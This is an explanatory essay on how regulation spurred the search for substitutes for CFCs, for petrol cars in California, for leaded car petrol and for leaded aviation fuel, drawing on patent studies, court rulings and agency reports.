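If companies had been hiding finished substitutes, they should have rushed to patent them after the treaty, for fear that competitors were working on the same molecules. Dugoua found that monthly patent applications rose gradually instead. DuPont and its competitor Allied did apply within weeks for a few patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some technologies, but most of their applications came after 1989. Of the 566 firms that patented on the substitutes after the treaty, 87 per cent had never done so before, and these newcomers produced 43 per cent of the patents. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes one company new to the search, Petroferm of Florida, whose chemist Michael Hayes had worked mostly on petroleum before he turned to a solvent that could replace CFCs.

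But the patent record misses some research. DuPont's spending in the 1970s hardly shows in it, perhaps because firms do not usually patent toxicity tests or boiling-point measurements. The lack of a rush of patents in late 1987 is therefore good evidence that firms had no stock of finished inventions, but weaker evidence that they had not built up knowledge about possible substitutes. The list of 14 molecules may also understate earlier research, because 12 of them come from a report published 15 months after the treaty, by which time chemists had dropped some of the candidates they had studied in the 1970s.

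Consumers who worried about ozone might have pushed companies to find substitutes even without a treaty. To test this, Dugoua went through 1,001 requests that firms later made to the EPA for permission to use a substitute in a particular application. She identified six molecules used only where consumers wouldn't see them, such as in cleaning precision parts or cooling large buildings. Patents on almost all of these rose sharply too. Boycotts are unlikely to explain this, since few shoppers would have known about chemicals like HCFC-123, but public alarm could still have affected their makers by making strict rules more likely.

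The Antarctic ozone hole is harder to rule out as a cause. Like the treaty, it gave people a reason to study CFC substitutes but not benzene, so a comparison with air pollutants cannot separate the effects of the two. Nor can timing. Patents stayed flat until 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole, but if Popp's average delay of 3.7 years applies here, research that began in response to the hole in 1985 would have led to patents in about 1989, when Dugoua's effect becomes significant. DuPont had already restarted its research a year before the treaty.

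The ozone hole probably affected research mainly by making restrictions likely, since substitutes still could not compete with CFCs while those remained legal. Even so, Dugoua's estimate does not isolate the effect of the treaty's signing in September 1987. As she notes, it also includes the effects of later amendments and the American law that implemented them. Her estimate is closer to the combined effect of a treaty, the threat of stricter ones and the science behind both.

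Public research may also have contributed. Dugoua knows of no grants or subsidies specifically for CFC substitutes, but NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory, was recording the properties of new refrigerants while governments revised the treaty.

Patents are also a poor guide to how ready a substitute is. The most cited patent in Dugoua's collection covers an asthma spray that uses HFC-134a, which doesn't help refrigerator manufacturers. ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants* reports that DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989. The company introduced its first Suva products in 1991, and by the end of 1994 it was making eight blends for cars, supermarkets, homes and restaurants. A burst of patents suggests that substitutes are moving from stage one to stage two and that stage three is still some years away.

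### A small first step

Dugoua accepts that Barrett's theory describes the treaty of 1987. Diplomats had tried and failed to agree on a full ban, and settled for a cut that industry thought it could manage. She argues that the theory goes wrong by treating the cost of cuts as fixed. If companies learn from the cuts they make, a cheap agreement now lowers the cost of a more ambitious one later. In the 2021 paper she adds this to Barrett's model with one equation:

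c<sub>t</sub> = c<sub>t−1</sub> × (1 − r)<sup>q<sub>t−1</sub></sup>

Here c<sub>t</sub> is the cost of cutting one more unit in the current period, q<sub>t−1</sub> is the amount cut in the previous period, and r is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The more a country has already cut, the less the next cut costs.

Suppose that two countries each emit 100 units of a gas, and that every unit either of them cuts is worth 1 million to each country. In each country, 50 units are easy to cut, at 1.1 million apiece, and 50 are hard, at 3 million apiece.

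In the first round, the countries consider the easy cuts. If both make them, each pays 55 million and gains 100 million, for a net gain of 45 million. A country that stays out while the other goes ahead gains 50 million without paying anything, so it does 5 million better by free riding. Any penalty above 5 million will therefore deter it from staying out. Neither country will make the hard cuts, since each would pay 150 million to gain 100 million.

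If the learning rate is 1 per cent, 50 easy cuts lower the price of a hard one from 3 million to 3 × 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 1.8 million. In the second round, each country can then make all its hard cuts for about 91 million and gain 100 million if the other does the same. An agreement that made no sense in the first round would now leave each country 9 million better off. But a country that stays out still gains 50 million from the other's cuts without spending anything, so the agreement needs a penalty of more than 41 million to keep both countries in.

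Learning therefore makes the stricter treaty worth having, but enforcement becomes more important because each country has more to gain by leaving. The Montreal Protocol included penalties from the start. Members restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them, and threatened to ban imports from non-members of products made with CFCs. A country with a large electronics industry had to weigh the benefit of cheap CFC solvents against the risk of losing export markets. Companies could also invest in substitutes more safely, knowing that these measures would stop competitors abroad from carrying on with CFCs. However, Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy.

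However, the equation leaves out expectations. It makes learning depend on past cuts, whatever caused them, so if countries would have made the easy cuts anyway, they would have learned just as much without a treaty. In practice, companies responded to cuts they expected. Patents were climbing by 1989, nine years before the 50 per cent cut was due, and AT&T had started work on its cleaner before anyone signed the treaty. Dugoua makes this point in her text, though not in the equation, and it is the stronger part of her argument.

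### From half to zero

Governments tightened the schedule twice in five years, in London and then in Copenhagen.

| Agreement | Target for the main CFCs in rich countries | Readiness of new refrigerants |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of 1986 levels by 1998 | Tested, but not on sale |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 | Factories under construction, toxicity tests unfinished |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero by 1996 | First products on sale |

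The treaty provided for these revisions by requiring governments to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) summarises the findings of the four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology panel's report was the work of 110 experts from 22 countries.

The economists agreed with Barrett about the first step, estimating that halving CFC use would cost little or nothing overall and need only modest investment. Their estimates for deeper cuts varied widely, and they expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs at first. The technology panel nevertheless thought it feasible to cut the five main CFCs by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000. It assumed that the HFCs and HCFCs then in testing would prove acceptable, although final results were at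 least two years away. Several companies were already building factories based on early results.

The governments that met in London in 1990 thus agreed to phase out CFCs completely before anyone knew for certain that the main substitutes were safe. They had more reason for confidence than in 1987, but there was still no refrigerant on the market to replace CFC-12 in new equipment. The panel expected new fluorinated chemicals to take over only about 40 per cent of the old CFC market, with changes in products and processes covering the rest. Much of the work that made a full phase-out look feasible therefore came from companies that used CFCs, such as AT&T, rather than from companies that made them.

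Falling costs do not fully explain why governments tightened the treaty. The estimated harm had also grown, which would have been a good reason to tighten it even if substitutes had become no cheaper. In 1987 the case for action rested on a prediction. By 1989 scientists had strong evidence that CFCs and related chemicals were destroying ozone over Antarctica, and they calculated that chlorine in the atmosphere would roughly triple by 2050 even if every country kept to the 1987 terms. Dugoua is probably right that the first agreement made the later ones easier, but her patent counts cannot show how much of the tightening was due to cheaper substitutes and how much to worse news about the ozone layer.

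### California's electric cars

Engineers do not always meet a deadline. In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, ordered the seven largest car makers to produce cars with no exhaust emissions, which in practice meant battery-electric cars. These had to make up 2 per cent of the new cars each company offered in the state in 1998, 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003. The order was technology-forcing, meaning it set a standard that existing technology could not meet at acceptable cost.

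The Board had some reason for optimism. In January 1990 General Motors had shown a working electric prototype, the Impact, and that spring the company announced plans to produce it. The car was therefore at stage two, but the battery was its weak point. The production version, the EV1, appeared in 1996 with lead-acid batteries that gave it a range of less than 100 miles in ordinary driving. In 1995 a panel of battery experts advised the Board that better batteries would not be commercially available before about 2000.

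In 1996 the Board dropped the targets for 1998 and 2001, and the car makers agreed in return to put a few thousand electric cars on the road as a demonstration. The Board kept the target for 2003 but later let companies meet much of it with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. Car makers sued, a federal court blocked the rule in 2002, and the Board rewrote it the next year. General Motors built a little over 1,100 EV1s, leased them, then took them back and crushed most of them.

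Plug-in cars passed 10% of new-car sales in California in about 2021, roughly 18 years after the mandate's original date. They ran on lithium-ion batteries, which first went on sale in 1991 for camcorders and improved for years because people wanted better phones and laptops. The mandate helped later, when Tesla earned money by selling surplus credits to other car makers. But setting a deadline could not by itself get the state the battery it needed by 1998.

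### Why one deadline held

The two cases differed from the start in their candidate substitutes. Chemists in 1987 could name molecules that would probably replace CFC-12, though they still had to test them, make them cheaply and adapt equipment to them. In 1990 nobody could name a battery that was likely to match a tank of petrol for range and price within eight years. Engineers had a list of battery types to try, but each had a serious drawback. "Known in principle" is therefore a stricter requirement than it sounds. The electric car was older than the refrigerator, but an affordable one with a long range was not yet a stage-one technology in any useful sense.

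The CFC deadlines were also firmer than those in California's electric car mandate. When governments revisited the CFC schedule, they chose earlier dates, so a company that delayed ran a growing risk. California's regulators had promised to review their mandate every two years, and the car makers were the main source of evidence on whether they could comply. A car maker that expected to lose money on every electric car had little reason to prove that it could build a good one, whereas DuPont could sell its substitutes at several times the price of CFCs.

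Competition made the CFC deadline still more credible. Hundreds of firms were working on substitutes, so a producer that told a government they were impossible risked being proved wrong by a competitor. Ford, Chrysler and General Motors, by contrast, pooled much of their battery research in a consortium in 1991. This saved money and gave them access to federal funds, but it also meant that none of them had to fear falling behind the other two.

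We cannot tell from one success and one failure which of these conditions mattered most. The two rules also differed in whether they cut off the supply of the old product, which may have been just as important. Under the Montreal Protocol, as amended, refrigerator manufacturers in rich countries could not buy newly made CFC-12 from 1996, even if they preferred it to the substitute, HFC-134a. California required companies to offer electric cars but let them keep selling petrol cars, so drivers who wanted to go more than 100 miles could still buy a petrol car.

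## How was lead removed from car petrol?

The United States began to remove lead from petrol with a rule much like California's for electric cars. From July 1974, larger filling stations had to offer unleaded petrol but could still sell leaded petrol. This time the rule worked, partly because it required no new invention. Oil companies had sold unleaded petrol before anyone added lead, and by 1925 American drivers could buy fuels that matched the performance of leaded petrol.

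### Knock and octane

A petrol engine squeezes a mixture of fuel and air before a spark lights it. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more power from each litre of fuel, but with poor fuel some of the mixture explodes too early and the engine "knocks", which wastes power and can damage the pistons. A fuel's octane number measures how well it resists knock. Testers compare the fuel with blends of iso-octane, which resists knock well, and heptane, which resists it badly. A fuel that performs like a blend with 90 per cent iso-octane has an octane number of 90.

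Petrol distilled straight from crude oil typically has an octane rating of only 60 to 75, according to the *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*, which the EPA produced with the US aid agency in 1999. The rating depends largely on the shape of the molecules. Eight carbon atoms in a straight chain score −19, while the same atoms in the branched arrangement of iso-octane score 100. A refiner can raise the rating by rearranging the molecules, which takes expensive equipment, or by blending in a high-octane liquid such as alcohol. Tetraethyl lead was the cheap option. A gram or less per litre adds 6 to 12 points.

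### "The only material available"

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in December 1921 that tetraethyl lead reduced engine knock. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, a history of the additive, writes that Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, had found at least one technically better additive, but a penny's worth of tetraethyl lead treated a gallon of petrol. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. In October 1924, five workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey were killed by it within a week, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of the fuel.

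The Ethyl Corporation sold the additive, and its partners, General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont, then argued that it had no substitute. Midgley told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that, as far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was "the only material available". Kettering made the same argument at a Public Health Service conference in May. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial disease at Harvard, told him that thousands of things would be better, and he offered her twice her salary if she could name one.

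Midgley himself knew of a substitute for lead. In October 1921, according to the American magazine The Nation, he drove a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol and praised the fuel to a meeting of engineers. A government report printed a week before the 1925 conference noted that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol to prevent knock. American drivers could also buy petrol blended with benzol, which is mostly benzene. One early advertisement for Ethyl petrol offered it alongside "Standard Benzol" and two brands of plain unleaded. A few months after the conference, Standard Oil's Frank Howard wrote privately to Kettering that benzol blends resisted knock at least as well as Ethyl, and that around Baltimore and Washington they were too well established to replace.

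So the claim was false, and the men who made it knew that. A narrower claim, that nothing else could raise the octane of the whole country's petrol so cheaply, is harder to dismiss. An alcohol blend needed 10 to 20 per cent alcohol. Ford, a competitor of General Motors, reported that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make, so each gallon of blend would have contained 1 to 4 cents' worth, compared with one cent's worth of lead. The alcohol also replaced some of the petrol, which narrows the gap, but nobody had shown that American distilleries could supply every car. Alcohol and benzene blends were both at stage three, on sale to ordinary drivers, but only alcohol was clearly safer than lead, because benzene causes cancer.

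Money was also a factor. Midgley calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year if it took a fifth of the market.

In January 1926, after about seven months' work, a committee of medical experts found "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol, but warned that longer exposure might prove harmful. One member, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, recommended that the search for less poisonous additives continue, but according to Kovarik nobody acted on this. For the next 40 years, most research on lead and health came from a laboratory run by Ethyl's medical director.

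### Catalytic converters

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides a year later. Car makers planned to meet these limits by fitting catalytic converters, which use platinum to turn these gases into less harmful ones in the exhaust. Lead ruins the platinum. General Motors had been working on converters for at least four years when it sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.

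Drivers were unlikely to buy cars that needed unleaded petrol unless they were sure of finding it, and filling stations had little reason to stock it before those cars existed. The EPA solved this in January 1973 by ordering every station that sold at least 200,000 gallons a year to carry an unleaded grade. Oil companies sued and lost on almost every point. Refining petrol without lead was "neither difficult nor very expensive", as Judge Wright (1974) wrote in *Amoco Oil Company et al., Petitioners, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent*. But decades of leaded fuel had left deposits in the industry's pipes, tanks and trucks, and the companies would have to clean or replace some of them.

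In April 1973 the EPA postponed the strict emission limits for a year. This threatened demand for unleaded petrol, because only cars sold in California, about a tenth of the market, were still certain to need converters. The agency kept its nationwide rule on unleaded petrol because Californians would drive their cars in other states. General Motors and Ford soon said they would fit converters to many cars sold outside California too.

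Cars with catalytic converters had filler pipes too narrow for a leaded nozzle, so each new model year added drivers who were supposed to buy unleaded petrol. But the EPA (1985) found that 16 per cent of vehicles that required unleaded were running on leaded. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports that unleaded cost about 7 cents a gallon more at the pump, although the difference in production cost was under 2 cents. Leaded petrol still made up about 40 per cent of sales in 1985, ten years after the first cars with converters.

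### The health case

The EPA addressed lead's toxicity in a separate rule. In November 1973 it ordered refiners to reduce the average lead content of all their petrol in steps, to 0.6 grams a gallon by 1978. The EPA (1973) estimated the cost at less than a tenth of a cent a gallon. Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges struck down the limits. The full court restored them in 1976, holding that the agency did not have to prove actual harm before it acted. After further delays, the first limits took effect in October 1979.

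These limits applied to the average across leaded and unleaded petrol, so a refinery could comply by selling more unleaded without taking any lead out of its leaded grade. Newell and Rogers report that the limits on refineries account for only about 36 per cent of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988, or just over half a million tons. The rest came from drivers replacing old cars. Converters would eventually have got rid of most of the lead, but the health rules cut lead use by 1981 to a level it would otherwise have reached in about 1987.

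The health rules nearly failed in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration considered relaxing them and most refiners were in favour. Several large refiners then realised that, as with DuPont, regulation could give them a commercial advantage. They had already paid for the equipment to comply, and would do better if the rules stayed and small refineries lost their exemptions. New evidence from the Centers for Disease Control made it embarrassing to relax the rules, and in 1982 the EPA instead tightened them, limiting lead to 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol.

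In March 1985 the EPA ordered a cut to 0.1 grams of lead per gallon by January 1986. Wilson (1985), in *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*, wrote that this would spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986. The agency estimated the year's benefits at $7.8 billion and the extra refining costs at $608 million. Three-quarters of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, an estimate based on new and less settled research, but the remaining benefits were still about three times the cost. That remainder included $222 million from cleaner exhausts, mainly because fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters with leaded petrol, so the health case still depended partly on the converters.

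The final US ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996, when leaded fuel made up 0.6 per cent of petrol sales. Average blood lead in young American children had fallen from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6, although removing lead from food cans and drinking water also helped. Small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### What replaced the lead

No single product took over from tetraethyl lead. Newell and Rogers give these shares for the octane that refiners had to replace in the final American cuts:

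| Source of octane | How it works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Isomerisation | Rearranges straight-chain molecules into branched ones | About 40% |
| MTBE and other additives | High-octane liquids, blended into the petrol | About a third |
| Alkylation, catalytic cracking and reforming | Join small molecules, break up large ones or turn chains into rings | Most of the rest |

Refineries could phase out lead in stages. The Slovnaft refinery in Slovakia first ran its existing reforming unit harder, then blended in MTBE, then added a unit to break down heavy oil, and finally installed isomerisation, reducing the lead in its petrol at each step. Brazil avoided the need for most of this equipment by blending 22 per cent ethanol into its petrol, much as Midgley had done in 1921.

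Older engines also needed some protection for their valve seats, the metal rings on which the valves close. Lead left deposits that cushioned the seats, and in laboratory tests unleaded fuel could wear them away. This is one reason the EPA stopped at 0.1 grams in 1986, even though its own figures supported a complete ban. By 1999 its guide listed the need for lead in older cars among the "myths" holding up phase-outs. Damage was rare in ordinary driving, and a mechanic could fit hardened seats where it occurred. Unleaded petrol also made spark plugs and exhaust systems last longer.

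Some of the replacements were also harmful. Reforming makes aromatics, ring-shaped molecules such as benzene, so a refinery that relied on it heavily could put more benzene into the air. The EPA considered this a minor risk compared with lead, and one that refiners could avoid by using isomerisation or alkylation instead. MTBE seeped into groundwater, and by 2000 California had decided to ban it. American law required the EPA, before prohibiting a fuel additive, to find that the ban would not lead to the use of another that was at least as dangerous. But this test concerned emissions from burning the fuel, and MTBE's main problem was leakage.

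### Trading the right to use lead

Small refineries often lacked the equipment to raise octane without lead, so the cuts would cost them more. From late 1982 the EPA let refineries that used less lead than the limit allowed sell the difference to refineries that used more.

Suppose two refineries each make 10 million gallons of leaded petrol a quarter with 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, and the limit falls to 0.5 grams. Each must cut 6 million grams of lead a quarter. The large refinery can replace lead for 1 cent a gram and the small one for 5 cents. If each meets the limit alone, the large refinery pays $60,000 and the small one $300,000.

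If the two refineries can trade rights at 3 cents a gram, the large one cuts 10 million grams for $100,000 and sells rights to 4 million grams for $120,000, leaving it $20,000 ahead. The small refinery cuts only 2 million grams for $100,000 and buys the rights for $120,000. Its total of $220,000 is $80,000 less than it would spend without trading. Together they still use 10 million grams of lead, as the limit requires, but the cost of removing the rest falls from $360,000 to $200,000.

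During 1985 refiners could also save unused rights for later. If the large refinery had kept its 4 million grams, it could have made another quarter's petrol at 0.5 grams after the limit fell to 0.1. Refiners saved 10.6 billion grams, more than the EPA's highest forecast.

By 1987, companies were trading rights to more than half of all the lead in use. Newell and Rogers conclude that trading and saving rights together cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. They had to estimate this because the EPA never collected comprehensive prices. Some participants cheated, and hundreds of service stations unexpectedly registered as refineries because they could add alcohol to leaded petrol, dilute the lead and sell the rights this earned them. Their error-filled reports swamped the agency's computer system. But adding alcohol was a cheap way to cut lead, although Ethyl's founders had told the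 public that no such additive existed.

Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell found that stricter limits led many more refineries to install isomerisation. Refineries that could cut lead cheaply were further ahead of the others in adopting it under trading than under fixed limits, as they should be in an efficient scheme. They did not test whether trading increased adoption overall or led to new inventions, so their result concerns the spread of equipment that refiners could already buy. For CFC refrigerants, restrictions also had to prompt the development work.

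### From Mexico to Algeria

Other countries followed the American route years later. Mexico introduced unleaded petrol in September 1990 for its 1991 cars, which would need catalytic converters. Sales of unleaded petrol rose as these cars spread, and rose faster after a tax change in 1992 narrowed the price gap with leaded petrol. Mexico stopped distributing leaded petrol by the end of 1997, ahead of its 2000 target. The European Union banned most leaded petrol in 2000.

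Drivers in more than a hundred countries could still buy leaded petrol in 2002, when UNEP began a campaign against it. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* dates the end of sales in most of Africa to 2006 and in most of Asia and the Pacific to 2007. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it. Its government announced the change in June 2021 and planned to let the state oil company sell leaded petrol until December, but stocks ran out in July. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) claims that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

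### Why sales lasted so long

By the 1990s unleaded petrol was cheap and proven. The EPA's guide put the extra cost to refiners at half a cent to 2 cents a litre, less than drivers saved on maintenance. The savings gave drivers a reason to switch without a ban, but they saw the higher price at the pump, while the lower repair bills came later, and many believed their engines needed lead. Lead also remained the cheapest source of octane for refiners wherever it was legal.

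Even when removing lead adds little to the cost of each litre, it can require a very large initial investment. The first refineries to use lead had little equipment beyond a distillation tower, and some in poorer countries were still like that in 1999. The next steps in upgrading a refinery at Perm, in Russia, would cost an estimated $340 million, though they would increase petrol and diesel output as well as octane. The need for investment explains a delay of several years better than one of several decades. In its guide, the EPA asked officials to consider phase-outs of six months or less, in which a country would import high-octane ingredients while its refineries were being upgraded.

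From 2000, Innospec, formerly Associated Octel, bribed officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying tetraethyl lead, the additive used in leaded petrol. By 2010 it was the only company still making the additive. Stanford University's database of corruption cases records about $6.3 million in illicit payments and another $2.9 million promised, in return for contracts that earned the company $60 million in profit. The American authorities also alleged that Innospec's agent in Iraq paid officials to make a competitor's substitute fail a field test, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC v. Innospec (D.D.C. 2010)*. Innospec pleaded guilty in the United States in March 2010. Its bribes probably prolonged sales in Iraq and Indonesia, but they cannot explain why many other countries still sold leaded petrol in 2002.

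Weak regulation probably explains more. A country with no limits on exhaust gases had few cars that needed unleaded petrol, so it lacked the demand that had brought the fuel to American filling stations. In Iraq, Indonesia and Algeria the state also owned refineries or oil companies, so tighter rules would have cost the government itself money. Free riding was a much smaller obstacle than it had been for CFCs, because most of the damage from lead falls on people who live near traffic.

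## Why do small aircraft still burn leaded fuel?

Most small aircraft with piston engines run on a petrol called 100LL, short for "100-octane low lead". Despite the name, it can contain up to 0.56 grams of lead per litre, about twice what the EPA allowed in leaded car petrol in 1982. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, reports in its *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) that the country has about 175,000 active piston aircraft, which burned some 180 million gallons of the fuel in 2023. American drivers use about that much petrol in half a day. At the maximum lead content, 180 million gallons of 100LL would contain about 380 tonnes of lead.

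### Octane and the single tank

Knock is more dangerous in an aeroplane than in a car. A car engine rarely runs at full power, but an aircraft engine does at take-off, when knock is most likely and the pilot has the least time to deal with a failing engine. Aircraft engines with high compression or a turbocharger generally need 100-octane fuel to avoid knock.

Many smaller engines do not need leaded fuel. The FAA has approved UL94, an unleaded fuel of about 94 octane, for most low-performance aircraft. A common industry estimate is that about 30 per cent of the fleet needs 100 octane but burns about 70 per cent of the fuel, because these aircraft are larger and fly more.

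Most of the other aircraft burn leaded fuel anyway. Many airports have only one tank for aviation petrol, so they fill it with the grade that every customer can use. American filling stations had a similar problem in 1974, and the EPA solved it by ordering the larger ones to stock a second grade. The FAA, by contrast, holds that airports should not have to buy extra tanks just for the transition.

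A new tank costs roughly $300,000 to $900,000. If all of the 3,200 or so airports that sell 100LL built one, it would cost about $1 billion to $2.9 billion in total. Spread over 20 years of sales at the present rate, that averages 27 to 80 cents a gallon before interest. The main difficulty is at small airfields, which sell too little fuel to recover the cost. By the summer of 2026, 212 airports offered some kind of unleaded aviation petrol.

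### How the FAA approves a fuel

The FAA approves fuels for particular engines and aircraft, so changing the fuel counts as modifying the aircraft. A fuel developer can apply for a supplemental type certificate, which permits the modification for a list of models. The developer must show that each model still meets the safety rules with the new fuel, but it keeps its test data private. The FAA also does not check whether the fuel damages pumps, hoses or storage tanks on the ground.

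The other route is fleet authorization, which Congress ordered the FAA to create in 2018. The agency leads the testing, which covers the supply chain as well as the aircraft. The fuel also needs a published standard from ASTM International, a body in which fuel producers, aircraft makers and other companies review each other's specifications.

Whichever route a fuel takes to approval, each aircraft then needs at least a new label by the fuel cap, a supplement to its handbook and an entry in its logbook, and some may need different pistons or ignition timing. The FAA has concluded that a drop-in replacement for 100LL is not feasible, partly because the specification for 100LL requires lead, so no unleaded fuel can meet it. The agency's test programme also failed to find an unleaded fuel that would meet the rest of the specification and work in every engine.

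### Three candidates

Three companies or partnerships have developed unleaded fuels of about 100 octane. The third fuel in the table, UL100, is also called UL100E.

| | G100UL | 100R | UL100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | General Aviation Modifications, Inc. (GAMI) | Swift Fuels | LyondellBasell and VP Racing |
| Composition | No ASTM standard; GAMI shares technical details only in confidence | Contains ETBE, an ether | Contains ethers |
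| Approval route | Supplemental certificate | Supplemental certificate; also seeking fleet authorization | Fleet authorization |
| Approved for | All spark-ignition piston engines and nearly all aeroplanes in the FAA's database, but not helicopters | Over 1,000 engine models, mostly less demanding ones | Nothing yet; FAA expects a decision in spring 2027 |
| Supply | Over 1 million gallons made; on sale at four airports | On sale since November 2024 | Made in bulk for testing |
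| Problems with materials in the FAA's plan | Sealant, paint and rubber seals | None listed | None listed |

G100UL has by far the widest approval. The million gallons produced so far would supply the American fleet for about two days.

The approvals for 100R are less useful than they might seem, because they do not yet cover the engines that need 100-octane fuel. *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the FAA added more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes in July 2026, although the agency's own plan describes the aeroplane list as approved in one place and in progress in another. The FAA also notes that Swift's approvals cover aircraft already approved for UL94. *Swift Plans Seven-Engine 100R Testing at FAA Technical Center* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Swift plans to test seven engines there, focusing on higher-compression models.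 In October 2026, Aviation Week's *Swift 100R Unleaded Avgas Approvals Grow In Europe* reported that European and British regulators had accepted American approvals of the fuel.

VP Racing expected UL100 tests to finish by September 2026, according to AVweb's *PAFI UL100E Testing Targets 2026 Completion*, and the FAA's July plan schedules full-scale testing to end in the autumn. UL100 and 100R contain ethers, the chemical family that includes MTBE, a petrol additive that seeped into American groundwater. The FAA plans to assess the toxicity of all three fuels.

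Complaints about G100UL concern damage to parts of the aircraft other than the engine. In June 2024 the manufacturer Cirrus warned that the fuel appeared to degrade the sealant in its aircraft's tanks. That December a Californian mechanic reported that the fuel damaged paint and that new nitrile seals swelled beyond their certified limits after five or six days in it. GAMI recommends seals made of other materials and disputes that its fuel caused the leaks and bubbled paint that some pilots have described. The FAA says surface preparation may also matter, which makes the cause hard to establish. The lack of similar complaints about the other two fuels in the FAA's plan is weak evidence in their favour, since UL100 is not yet on general sale.

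All three developers support, or intend to support, mixing their fuel with 100LL in an aircraft's tank, but none supports mixing it with a rival's fuel. A pilot who leaves home with half a tank of G100UL and lands at an airport that sells only 100R could therefore be stuck. This causes little trouble while 100LL is available nearly everywhere, because it mixes with all three fuels, but pilots will lose that option once it disappears. The FAA is testing blends of the rival fuels and warns that the country could split into regional fuel markets if they prove incompatible.

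### The California ruling

In 2011 the Center for Environmental Health (CEH), a non-profit, sued companies that sold or distributed aviation petrol in California. It relied on Proposition 65, a state law that requires warnings about toxic chemicals. The parties settled in 2014 through a consent judgment, which a court can enforce. The companies, whose fuel businesses operated at 24 airports, agreed to put up warning signs and to sell the fuel with the least lead that was both "approved for aviation use" and "commercially available". A fuel was commercially available if the seller could get it "on a consistent and sustained basis", at prices and in quantities "sufficient to meet demands of the customers". CEH had to prove that a fuel qualified.

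A clause like this is an availability condition, meaning a restriction takes effect only once somebody judges a substitute available. Some rules on mercury work the same way. In January 2025 CEH argued that G100UL had met the condition, and asked the court to make 17 of the companies sell it and to cut the permitted lead from 0.56 to 0.013 grams a litre.

CEH argued that a fuel counted as available under the condition if a company could buy it and offer it to customers. The FAA had certified G100UL, and its producer, Vitol, said it could make enough for any seller in California at a price slightly above that of 100LL. Vitol had already signed contracts to supply three airports in the state.

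The companies replied that a fuel is commercially available only if customers want it, and approved only if the FAA has cleared it for general use. Helicopters could not legally use G100UL. A manufacturers' association, counting helicopters, experimental aircraft and light sport aircraft, estimated that the fuel left out 17 per cent of the fleet, while GAMI put the share below 3 per cent. Piper, Cirrus, Textron and other manufacturers had not approved G100UL for their products. The companies also feared that dropping 100LL at single-tank airports would break federal law.

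On 30 May 2025, Judge S. Raj Chatterjee of Alameda County Superior Court ruled for the companies in his *Order Denying Motion of CEH to Enforce and Modify Consent Judgment*. He held that "approved for aviation use" meant approved for "all aircraft types in the general aviation fleet". He read "commercially available" as requiring likely demand, which required a general industry consensus that the fuel was safe, compatible and effective. He didn't decide whether G100UL had damaged any aircraft. He called the health hazards of leaded fuel "undisputed and disturbing" but found the motion premature, and left CEH free to try again.

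The wording of the settlement partly supports him. The parties had observed that sellers could not offer unleaded car petrol in place of 100LL because some aircraft could not use it. The earlier draft, Alameda County Superior Court's *[Proposed] Consent Judgment*, also mentioned a refiner that was seeking approval for a lead-free fuel for all aircraft. Helicopters make up only about 1.5 per cent of the fleet, but a police or rescue helicopter that cannot refuel at a single-tank airport is a serious problem.

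The requirement for consensus is harder to defend. It makes a substitute's availability depend on manufacturers that risk lawsuits if they approve a new fuel and lose little if they wait. CEH suggested the manufacturers had financial reasons to object. The judge answered that GAMI and Vitol had financial interests too, and that the opposition came from competing manufacturers, trade groups and some pilots. GAMI had also made consensus less likely by declining to seek an ASTM standard and sharing its data only in confidence. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Final ruling preserves avgas availability in California* reports that the group approved of the ruling and that its president said forcing an insufficiently tested fuel on the fleet would be unsafe.

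The parties argued over the word "available", which the settlement had defined partly by repeating it. Nobody in the case disputed that lead is harmful. The settlement would have left less to argue about if it had set a minimum share of aircraft models, a monthly volume and a maximum price, but the parties would have had to choose those numbers in 2014, before any of the three fuels was on sale.

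### A law that keeps leaded fuel on sale

In 2024, Congress prohibited airports that accept federal grants and sold 100LL in 2022 from restricting its sale before the end of 2030, unless a qualifying replacement becomes available sooner. Airports that break this rule can be fined up to $5,000 a day. Alaska has a separate provision because many of its communities depend on small aircraft and receive fuel only once a year.

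| Rule | Aircraft the substitute must suit | What else it must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| California settlement, as the court read it | All types | Industry consensus and likely demand |
| Federal law on airports | "Nearly all" piston aircraft and engine models | An industry or other suitable standard, and actual sale at the airport |
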